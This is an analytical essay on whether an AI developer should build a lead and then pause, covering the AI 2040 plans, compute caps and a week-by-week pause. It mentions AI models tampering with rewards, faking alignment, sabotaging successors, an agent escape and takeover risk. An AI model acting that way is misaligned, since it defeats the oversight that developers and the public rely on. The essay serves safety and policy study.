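Cobb draws a lesson from mirror life and from gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. He thinks people should debate whether to develop a technology while it is not yet commercial, and that it is already too late to do much to restrict AI development. The training delays of 2026 suggest that he is too pessimistic, since AI companies did stop some work even with large financial interests involved. But they stopped for weeks, and he is probably right that a longer halt would have been easier to arrange ten years earlier.

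This creates a problem for the lead-then-slow strategy, which postpones restraint until AI is close to its most dangerous stage. In biology, competitors could join because stopping early required them to give up little enough. Researchers can learn more from a late pause, though, because they have powerful systems to study. The biologists of 1974 stopped so early that they could barely measure the risks, and the scientists who warned about mirror life had no mirror bacterium to test.

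## How would a leader use its lead during an intelligence explosion?

Many advocates of the lead-then-slow strategy would stop much later than the biologists of 1974 did, once AI can do most AI research. They expect the danger to rise steeply from then on, but they also expect AI to do years of safety research in a few months. A leader with three months available would stop improving its models, look for signs of misalignment, retrain, and then decide whether to trust its AI with further alignment research. Some of the people who have planned this in the most detail think the plan would probably fail.

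### Why wait until AI can do AI research?

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises a scenario from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which companies race at nearly full speed and AI takes over all coding in early 2030. AI software research then runs 5 times as fast as in 2026. It runs 25 times as fast by the middle of the year, when AI outperforms the best human AI researchers, and 250 times as fast late in the year, when AI outperforms top experts in nearly every field. Superintelligence follows in early 2031.

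In early 2030, people in this scenario have a month to deal with five months of progress at today's pace. By the end of the year, they have a month to deal with more than twenty years' worth. A month's delay is therefore more valuable late in the explosion than near its start. The policy writer Samuel Hammond, quoted in thezvi, similarly thinks full automation would bring an improvement as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least once a day.

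Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, think a shortage of computing power or data could keep progress near its current speed even after AI does most of the research. But they warn that accidents become more likely if models improve much faster than companies can monitor them, and that a misaligned model in charge of building its successor would be even worse.

The other reason to wait is that AI could do much of the safety work. Fist and Khan describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days each to work on the same open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, and the researchers improved it by 23%.

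Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2040* with four others, combine these points in a rough roadmap for a careful company, which *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. The later a company stops, the more its AI can help. They would stop once a model is capable enough that it could take over both AI research and safety research if it were trustworthy. This makes sense only if the company can keep its models under control until then. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk before that point in exchange for more time once they reach it.

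They would stop earlier if the company couldn't control its models, if its lead was long enough for two pauses, or if its security was poor. If China's progress came mostly from stolen American models and methods, an early slowdown would use up almost no lead, because China would slow down too.

### Plans A to D

How long a leader can pause depends on who else is willing to slow down. Greenblatt set out four plans in 2025, labelled A to D in descending order of political will, and the AI Futures Project has developed them since. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes who would act in each. Plan A needs an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China. In Plan B the US government takes the danger seriously but has no such agreement, so it tries to build a lead of at least a year and use it for alignment research. In Plan C the government does little,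 and one or more fairly worried companies slow down on their own. In Plan D the leading company isn't worried, and only a handful of its employees work on the problem.

*AI 2040* adds a Plan C+, in which American regulation slows all the country's companies. The estimates of risk and time in this table are Lifland's, as Hamamoto reports them, for plans that begin in early 2029:

| Plan | Who slows down | Lead available | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance that misaligned AI takes over |
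|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States, China and others | None needed | About 6 years | 28% |
| B | The United States, which also sabotages China's projects | At least a year | 2–3 years | 50% |
| C+ | All American companies | The US lead over China | 1.5 years | 55% |
| C | The leading company | 1–12 months | 1.1 years | 60% |
| D | Nobody | Unspent | 1 year | 75% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. By his estimates, Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D but lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. Plan C+ adds nearly five more months but lowers the risk by only another 5 points. A few extra weeks could hardly reduce the risk that much alone, so Plan C's benefit must come largely from when the company slows down and how much it spends on safety.

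Greenblatt is more hopeful. He puts the risk of takeover at about 45% in Plan D and 20% in Plan C, though the two figures may rest on slightly different definitions. If he is right, a company that uses its lead well could more than halve that risk. But in *AI 2040*, all five writers who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely, at 25–50%. They give Plan C 10–20% and Plan A 3–15%.

### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

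The best-known story about spending a lead is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and the leading company finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts that model down, returns to an older and weaker one, and trains new models whose written reasoning people can follow. The US government uses the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to give the company its American rivals' computing power, so the company can do more safety work without falling behind China.

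In Plan C of *AI 2040*, the leading American company reluctantly pauses when AI is about to automate all of its research. Rivals catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and stay comfortably ahead of China, so recursive self-improvement resumes. The story then follows the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Larsen, Lifland and their co-authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan".

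### Plan A and Plan B in *AI 2040*

Plan A is the "verified slowdown" that Axios covered in July 2026. Scott Alexander, a contributor, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that its "linchpin" is joint regulation with China. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training, while companies keep selling access to existing models. Research restarts in 2030, nearly all of it public. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and developers then stop making it more capable for about five years while they work on alignment. That is about twenty times as long as a company with a three-month lead could stop at a similarly advanced stage.

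Plan B is what the AI Futures Project would do if China refused. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to get a deal. He would have the United States "resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China" only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, while trying to slow China down.

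Under this rule, if China were a year behind and advancing slowly, American developers could advance slowly too, and would speed up only if China came close to overtaking them. Lifland would therefore use some of the lead immediately for a chance of peace, whereas a company following Plan C saves nearly all of it for the end.

The most dangerous part of Plan B is how it would slow China. In the *AI 2040* version, the government merges the main American laboratories into one project, and the rivalry grows from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war. Larsen and his co-authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B, because a government might carry out the sabotage without slowing its own AI development.

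### Caps, old models and AI labour

The AI Futures Project has proposed several practical ways to slow down. It designed them as rules for the US government to impose on every company, but a leader could apply most of them to itself.

One proposal is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Under such a limit, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research and that something like 10% would be better.

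Companies could relabel capability work as safety work, so the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then pay for the research and give the benefits to its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best systems, because publishing the experiments could reveal trade secrets, so auditors could allow some exceptions.

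It is hard to predict how much such a cap would slow progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. But the model excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is when a leader would most need the cap to work. A fixed cap also provides most of its extra time early, when AI is weaker and the time is less valuable.

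Another option is to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This waiting period is much longer than the 60–90 days Amodei proposed. It would keep the newest models from sabotaging the research that produces their successors, and the public would get to use each model before it could help build the next one.

A leader could also move its AI systems from capabilities research to safety. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, it can make this shift without any employee changing jobs. Greenblatt and Larsen would have the AI systems study how misalignment arises, build tests, improve security and develop ways to verify an agreement with China. Better verification could turn a company's three-month lead into a much longer international slowdown.

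The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option is a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. In its example, three companies would each be allowed to run about a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per month. The forecasters think this might lower the total risk from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A company with a safer design could move faster under this limit. But the assessors would have to estimate a risk nobody has measured, under pressure from companies that wanted a low number.

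### A three-month lead, week by week

Greenblatt and Larsen don't give a timetable, but a company with a 13-week lead might fit the main steps into it like this:

| Weeks | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Secures the weights and stops capability work |
| 2–4 | Audits its best model and investigates warning signs |
| 5–8 | Retrains the model and audits it again |
| 9–10 | Tests whether it does good safety research |
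| 11 | Decides whether to trust it |
| 12–13 | Keeps these weeks in reserve |

A company can cut off most employees' access to the weights in one week, but it must already have built most of its protection against foreign governments. Its AI could help build that protection, but a misaligned model could leave gaps to exploit later, so people would have to watch it closely or use a model too weak to plot against them.

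The company also has to stop training and capability research while still running its best model, which it needs for safety work. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models after the September 2026 escape, but doing that here would deprive the safety work of the model it needs.

In weeks 2 to 4, researchers look for hidden aims in the model. Anthropic describes running many audits in parallel, including interpretability and prompts that take the model out of its usual assistant role. The researchers might find that the model tampers with its own rewards or only pretends to share its developers' aims. They would then try to identify the cause quickly and approximately, because a full explanation could take longer than the lead lasts.

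Next, the researchers rewind the later stages of training to a point before the fault and try again. If each attempt takes ten days, they have time for two or three. If the cause lies in pretraining, rewinding the later stages may not be enough, and a new pretraining run could use up the whole lead. They must also avoid training the model merely to pass their audits, so they should keep some tests that they never use to improve it. If the model repeatedly fails in the same way, then under Anthropic's method they would change plans and try to explain why alignment seems out of reach.

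By week 9 the company may have a model that shows no signs of plotting, but it still has to find out whether the model is good at safety research. The roadmap suggests giving it problems whose solutions experts have not published, or making a model forget an idea and seeing whether it can rediscover the idea.

In week 11, the company decides whether to make what Greenblatt and Larsen call a "handoff", after which AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors and would also make the strategic decisions. This would be safe only if each generation were good enough at alignment to make the next one at least as trustworthy. The company keeps two weeks in reserve because its AI will also need time to work carefully before a rival catches up.

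If the company decides that it can't trust the model, it could keep its capability work stopped, let itself be overtaken, and offer its safety methods to the new leader. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may turn out to be the right choice, but they expect chief executives to resist it strongly. They also consider copying human brains into software so that people could keep up with AI. Greenblatt very roughly estimates that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and a huge budget, which makes it almost hopeless for a company with only a few months.

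### How much work fits into three months?

If a leader has a lead of L months and its AI does safety research k times as fast as its human staff, it can get at most k × L months of human-speed work from that lead. A three-month lead is therefore worth up to 15 months of work at k = 5 and up to 75 months, or more than six years, at k = 25. The race scenario's multiples of 5, 25 and 250 are a useful range for k, but they refer to AI software research in general. The multiple for safety research could be lower because much of that research is harder to check.

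Some of the work can't go faster. Training runs need a certain amount of time on the available chips, and people have to understand a result before they can rely on it. Let f be the share of the work, measured in time at human speed, that AI can't accelerate. The whole programme then runs 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k) times as fast as it would without AI. A three-month lead is worth this many months of human-speed work:

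| k | AI can accelerate everything | AI can't accelerate 10% | AI can't accelerate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| 25 | 75 | 22 | 9 |
| 250 | 750 | 29 | 10 |

If AI can't accelerate a tenth of the safety work, the total can't exceed 30 months, however fast the AI is. A leader that waited until k rose from 25 to 250 would gain only seven months of safety work and would have to deal with a far more dangerous model. If AI could accelerate everything, the same wait would multiply the work by ten. The best time to stop therefore depends heavily on how much of safety research AI can't accelerate, which the leader can find out beforehand by using AI for real safety projects.

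The leader could also slow down without stopping, by keeping some computing power for capabilities. Suppose progress is proportional to computing power and the leader and its rival would progress equally fast at full effort. If the leader keeps a share c of its computing power for capabilities, it loses 1 − c months of lead every month, so its lead lasts L / (1 − c) months. During that time, only a share 1 − c goes to safety. The two effects cancel, so the maximum safety work is still k × L.

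For a three-month lead and k = 25, the results in months are:

| Share kept for capabilities | Time until the rival catches up | Safety work if AI can accelerate everything | Safety work if AI can't accelerate 10% | Capability progress in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 75 | 22 | 0 |
| 25% | 4 | 75 | 27 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 75 | 35 | 3 |
| 75% | 12 | 75 | 49 | 9 |

Going slowly gives long experiments more time to finish, so it produces more safety work than a full stop when AI can't speed up everything. But the leader's models also become more capable along the way, whereas a full stop leaves researchers with one fixed model to understand. In the race scenario, nine months of progress take AI from automating coding to outperforming top experts in nearly every field, and safety methods that work at the beginning might fail by the end.

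A leader can also have more time before a rival catches up than its current lead suggests. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4–8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China relies heavily on American models and methods. A leader might also make up some of the lost ground after a pause, though AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* leaves open how much.

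### Are a few months enough?

Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even with AI accelerating the safety work, and that no country has a lead that long. He and his co-authors expect the safety teams in Plan C to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. He estimates that Plan A provides 5,000 times as many years of safety researchers' work as Plan D, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety.

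Supporters of a shorter pause can agree with all of this and still prefer it to no pause, because a company can decide how to use its own three-month lead even though it can't sign a treaty with China. The roadmap describes AI takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome". Larsen and Greenblatt, who wrote it, disagree widely about the risk of takeover in Plan C, which Larsen puts at roughly 70% and Greenblatt at 20%. They are judging much the same plan, so most of the gap probably comes from how hard they expect alignment to be and how much of it they think AI can do.

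### Who checks the AI's research?

AI could produce safety research faster than people can check it. The experiment that Fist and Khan describe had a measurable result, so the models could try many ideas and keep the best. There is no such measure for questions like whether a training method will still work on a much more intelligent system. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about this kind of conceptual research. A model might make an honest mistake or, if it is misaligned, deliberately make a bad method look good.

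A partial answer is to start with work that people can check, such as a security system that testers can attack or an experiment that researchers can repeat. But AI can't speed up the human review. If review and other slow work make up 30% of the total, even AI that works 250 times as fast as people would complete only 10 months of work in three months. Greenblatt and Larsen also think more intelligent models might not speed up research at this stage, because the company would have to hold them back until people understood their results. Only a handoff would remove that limit, but the company needs the results to decide whether a handoff is safe.

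### Would the leader notice the moment?

A leader that saves its lead for the right moment has to recognise that moment. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026 took eleven weeks. In the race scenario, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best AI researchers in about six months, so an equally long assessment would take nearly half of that time.

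Greenblatt and Larsen think a typical company would make its models too capable too quickly, while insisting that people stayed in charge. Control would then pass to AI without anyone deciding it should, because people could no longer follow the work.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that an adjustable slowdown is better than a full stop because nobody can time a pause precisely. A government could set a cap that rises over time and adjust the pace as evidence comes in. The essay also proposes a hard limit on computing power for research, with a tax below that limit that increases with use. A company could do something similar by moving a larger share of its computing power to safety each time AI took over another part of its research. The company would use up some of its lead too early, but a late warning would do less damage.

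A leader that waits might also get help from government. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and a government that refused to act in 2026 might act during an intelligence explosion. But a company with a three-month lead can't wait long for a new law. The AI Futures Project recommends practising now by requiring companies to use 5–20% of their computing power for safety, so that they and auditors already know how to slow down when they need to.

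A waiting period depends less on recognizing when to slow down, because it applies to every sufficiently advanced model, even if no one has raised a warning. But a company has the strongest reason to exempt the models that would help its research most.

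## Is it sound to get ahead now in order to slow down later?

The lead-then-slow strategy rests on several claims, and one can accept some and reject others. Scott Alexander defended one version in autumn 2026. In Vitalik Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the companies that care most about alignment first widen their lead over the others. They then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it at the last moment before anyone else catches up.

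*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) gives an economic reason for getting ahead now in order to slow down later. Closer monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says the company did not influence his views.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A month of delay does more for safety near the most dangerous stage than it would earlier.
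2. A leader that plans to slow down at that stage will do so.
3. A careful company can build a useful lead without speeding up its rivals so much that the danger grows.
4. If the careful company stopped alone now, less careful ones would take its place and the world would be no safer.
5. One developer can safely hold the power that a long lead would give it.

If all five are true, a careful developer should get ahead now and slow down later.

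### Is a month worth more later?

Amodei's case for waiting is that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, whereas he calls those of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He is probably right about experiments on misbehaviour, because researchers could not have learned from any chatbot of 2023 what they learned from the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

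But some of the necessary work doesn't require a powerful model. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a pause would require a way for rivals to verify that everyone had stopped. Governments had taken decades to build such systems for other technologies, they wrote, and "We don't have that long." Work on verification could have started in 2023. Four days after Anthropic's article, the Future of Life Institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) recalled the institute's own call for a pause in March 2023, which the companies had ignored.

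A six-month pause in 2023 would have given governments time for only a small part of that work, and they could have started the work without stopping any training. The lost years are therefore a better argument for building institutions early than for having paused early.

A company also has less money at stake if it slows down early. In early 2023 Anthropic was reportedly trying to raise $300 million, whereas by November 2026 it had promised its suppliers about $895 billion. A slowdown also gets harder to enforce over time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that inspectors can find large collections of chips more easily than new research ideas, and that better ideas make every hidden chip more useful. Suppose an agreement misses 1% of the world's AI chips, and training methods then become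 ten times as efficient. The hidden chips can now do as much as 10% of the world's chips could when the agreement began. Carlsmith wants people to start "building the brakes" so that they can slow down if the evidence warrants it.

A leader can also stop too soon. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and if he is right, a company that stopped in 2026 might use up its lead before the lead was worth much. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about this mistake. She thinks stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping it too late, and expects people would start again if the technology was that valuable. That is a good argument for a pause that everyone joins, but a weaker one for a company that pauses alone, because the company can restart its research but can't get back the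 lead it gave up.

A month near the end is therefore more useful for alignment experiments than an earlier one. But a company that waits until then to slow down may find that nobody has built a way for it and its rivals to pause together.

### Why a leader might wait again

A plan is time-inconsistent if it looks best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Suppose a leading company can slow down in 2027 or in 2028. Either way, it loses 10 in sales that year and later gets a safety benefit worth 16 to it. Its managers are under pressure to show good results now, so they count anything in a future year at only half its real value.

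| Year of the decision | Value of slowing down in 2027 | Value of slowing down in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 5 = +3 |
| 2028 | No longer possible | 8 − 10 = −2 |

In 2027 the managers sincerely plan to race for another year and slow down in 2028. When 2028 arrives, the lost sales are immediate, so slowing down no longer looks worthwhile and they keep racing. If they could also slow down in 2029, that would now look worth 3, and they would make the same plan again. If 2028 was the last chance, they never slow down, even though at full weight the slowdown was worth 6 from the beginning.

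Even managers who weigh the future properly may keep postponing a slowdown, because each delay can have a good reason. Next month's AI will be better at safety research, and the company's lead may be longer by then. A promise to slow down also benefits the company before it is kept, by attracting employees and perhaps easing officials' worries. When the time comes to slow down, the company already has those benefits, and only the drawbacks remain.

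Politics can have a similar effect on a country. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if the United States merged its AI developers into one project to beat China. The merger might lengthen the country's lead but make it harder to pause at the crucial time, because the country would have justified the project as a race. Officials readily use that justification. Bessent, for example, said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause."

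Companies have already gone back on safety promises as their models improved. Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is the clearest case, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes others. Several companies that once broadly prohibited military uses of their AI now work with the armed forces.

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the chief executives of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, asking them to pause. In the letter, reproduced in thezvi, he quoted the companies' old promises to stop under certain conditions and told them, "That moment is here." OpenAI had just restricted work on Astra under its own rules, so it was keeping part of its promise. But it had no interest in an extended pause, and Altman still meant to release Astra soon. A company in that position can honestly say that it slowed down, while putting off the longer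 slowdown that would be a much greater sacrifice.

The usual remedy is to set a penalty in advance for failing to wait. In the example, a penalty of more than 2 for racing on in 2028 would change the managers' decision. Amodei's proposed law, with its compulsory waiting period, could work this way. A voluntary waiting period is less reliable because the people bound by it can also abolish it.

### Does getting ahead make everyone hurry?

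Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks Alexander's plan is much the same as ordinary acceleration. Both start from the idea that powerful AI is dangerous and that the good side must therefore build it first. He judges a plan by what would happen if everybody followed it, a test he learned partly from Alexander's own essays. This plan does badly on the test because most companies consider themselves careful. If three companies all speed up to gain a lead, and each reaches the dangerous stage two months sooner, none of them is further ahead and all have lost two months in which they could have prepared.

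*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. This second choice depends on those companies being ahead of everyone else when they pause, although he isn't recommending a race for its own sake. If they race one another to get ahead, they may have less time and trust one another less by the time they have the lead.

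There is some evidence that leading AI companies race one another. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

The best-known attack on Anthropic's version of the strategy is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as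 it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signers agree on little beyond their distrust of Anthropic. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nobel and Turing prize winners, the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" became a leading voice for building AI as fast as possible. This breadth is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who want AI to stop. But the campaigners want Anthropic to halt, which Verdon presumably doesn't, and the statement doesn't propose what the company should do instead. It also doesn't compare Anthropic's safety work with that of its rivals. It singles the company out because Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company.

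### The "race to the top"

Amodei responds to such criticism by saying that Anthropic changes how its competitors behave. He says this is what he means by a "race to the top", not a rush to finish safe AI before others finish unsafe AI. It works partly through recruits, who tell the companies they turned down what drew them to Anthropic. When a few recruits name the same responsible practice, he says, those companies become more interested in it "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar influence.

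He admits that although the strategy works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field", and he thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and it weakens the case for being first. If a company in second place can still raise standards, it can get some of the benefit without the extra acceleration.

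CA23 (2026), a severe critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices and that its models are better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. But a rival has more to gain by ignoring a slowdown than by copying it, so the practices most likely to spread through recruitment are those that rivals can adopt without slowing down, such as hiring an interpretability team or publishing a longer report.

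Whether the benefits outweigh the acceleration depends partly on how long a lead the careful company can get. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a careful company leads and 50% if a careless one does. If a careful company joins the race and has an even chance of leading it, the average risk falls from 50% to 40%. Joining is then worthwhile as long as the extra competition adds less than 10 points to the risk. Now suppose the careful company's lead would be so short that it could reduce the risk only to 45%. The average then falls to 47.5%, so joining is worthwhile only if the extra competition adds less than 2.5 points.

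These numbers are invented, but the short lead is realistic. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with a usable lead of less than a month, and the gaps between the leading American companies in 2026 make that plausible. A company that hopes to justify racing now by slowing down later therefore needs either a much longer lead or good evidence that it is hardly speeding anyone up. Amodei's admission makes it difficult for Anthropic to claim the second.

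### Can it be right to stop alone?

Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is that other developers would carry on. Favaro and Clark write that one laboratory could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. A lone pause would change which company leads without starting the wider public discussion they want, and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an agreement would have to specify in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

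The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* raises the objection that a company that asks its rivals to agree on when to stop can keep building until they do. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, adds that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, and he thinks a global pause can't be achieved without China. If every company keeps building while it waits for an agreement that may never come, their willingness to join one won't slow development.

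Some critics therefore urge companies and their staff to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) defends this as the natural thing to do for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone, and thinks such a person needs a very good reason to continue. Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that focus mainly on SURA. Decker shares his objection and expects that if the leading companies stopped, the trailing ones would catch up and take greater risks.

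Geoffrey Irving, who also signed the statement against Anthropic, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous, and one company's example so helpful to others, that stopping alone can be rational. He adds that this depends on how great the danger is.

Suppose a company considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing its lead. Stopping is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. If a joint stop would lower the risk by 30 points and rivals have a one-in-five chance of following, stopping lowers it by 6 points on average, which isn't enough. If AI becomes more dangerous and a joint stop would lower the risk by 60 points, the average is 12 and the company should stop. The case for stopping is stronger if the company's own research creates risk, and weaker if a less careful rival would take the lead.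 Irving and Anthropic could agree on this arithmetic but disagree about how likely rivals are to follow and how much worse they would be as leaders.

Irving's later proposal, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), makes a mistake less damaging. In it, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, but resumes if nobody follows. If it waits six weeks for a response and gets none, it loses at most about six weeks of its lead. During the pause, its researchers work on alignment and products, so it doesn't have to lay anyone off. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and adjusts the definition as others join.

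A conditional pause is a good answer to the fear of losing the lead permanently, though a company that was only three weeks ahead would be behind when it resumed. It is harder to decide whether the pause has worked, because a rival might announce a partial delay for other reasons or hint that it would stop next month. Irving says that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence, so persuading them to promise a conditional pause may be no easier than persuading them simply to pause. A company could reduce the difficulty by publishing a deadline and a short list of what would count as a response before it pauses.

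Anthropic's objection is convincing against a long stop that continues whatever its rivals do. It is much weaker against a short, conditional stop, and the six-week delay of November 2026 suggests that Anthropic could manage one. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because of the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. But he also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That would be a unilateral stop, so he seems to accept Irving's point that enough danger can outweigh the loss of a lead.

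A pause among several leading companies would reduce the risk of being overtaken, but it may be illegal for competitors to agree to one without government involvement. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. Samuel Hammond suggests an agreement under the Defense Production Act that would exempt companies from competition law for limited purposes, including coordinated delays. Such an agreement would not include China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. American companies could try a short pause among themselves before knowing whether this is right, because the Chinese developers are months behind.

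### Who holds the power that comes with a lead?

A developer with a year's lead can use that time to make its AI safe, but it will also have more powerful AI than anyone else for that year. During an intelligence explosion, that could be an enormous advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* presents an argument that the first project to build AGI could develop into a world government. It suggests that such a project would be better run by a coalition of democracies, under explicitly temporary rules, than by a private company.

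Davidson and Hadshar ask whether Western countries should merge their AI projects. A single project would have no Western competitors and could combine all their computing power. If this gave it a longer lead over China, it could pause for longer. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models, while bureaucracy and a lack of competition could slow the Americans down. Davidson and Hadshar therefore don't know whether the merger would lengthen the lead.

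Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that merging AI projects into one would concentrate power. Competing companies employ people who can recognise and expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best AI for itself. A few of its leaders might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, which hardly any outside experts would be able to notice, and use it to take over the country. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that merging would therefore do more harm than good, but they consider the question very uncertain.

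Davidson and Hadshar's judgement depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is much lower than the estimates of many people who favour a long slowdown. Suppose that a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger removes 2 points and is a mistake. If it starts at 60%, close to Lifland's estimates for a race with a short pause, the merger removes 12 points and is worthwhile. Someone who thinks a dictatorship would be less bad than a takeover, because people might eventually overthrow it, would accept the merger at a lower starting risk. Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that a merger would reduce takeover risk significantly. If they are right, it would be a mistake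 at either starting risk.

The same trade-off applies to a single company. Someone very worried about misalignment may want the most careful company to have a long lead, while someone more worried about tyranny will want several companies to stay close together. The signers of the November statement took the second view when they rejected Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Carlsmith worries that many kinds of international slowdown would also concentrate power, because somebody has to decide who may continue and when.

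Davidson and Hadshar suggest several ways to keep a leader from becoming too powerful. The law could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Both measures would limit the leader's power by shrinking its lead, which would leave less time for a slowdown. Outside supervision of how the leader trains and uses its AI would fit the lead-then-slow strategy better, because it needn't help competitors catch up. But the supervisors would have to understand the world's most advanced systems and be able to overrule the company that built them, which might by then be more powerful than they were.
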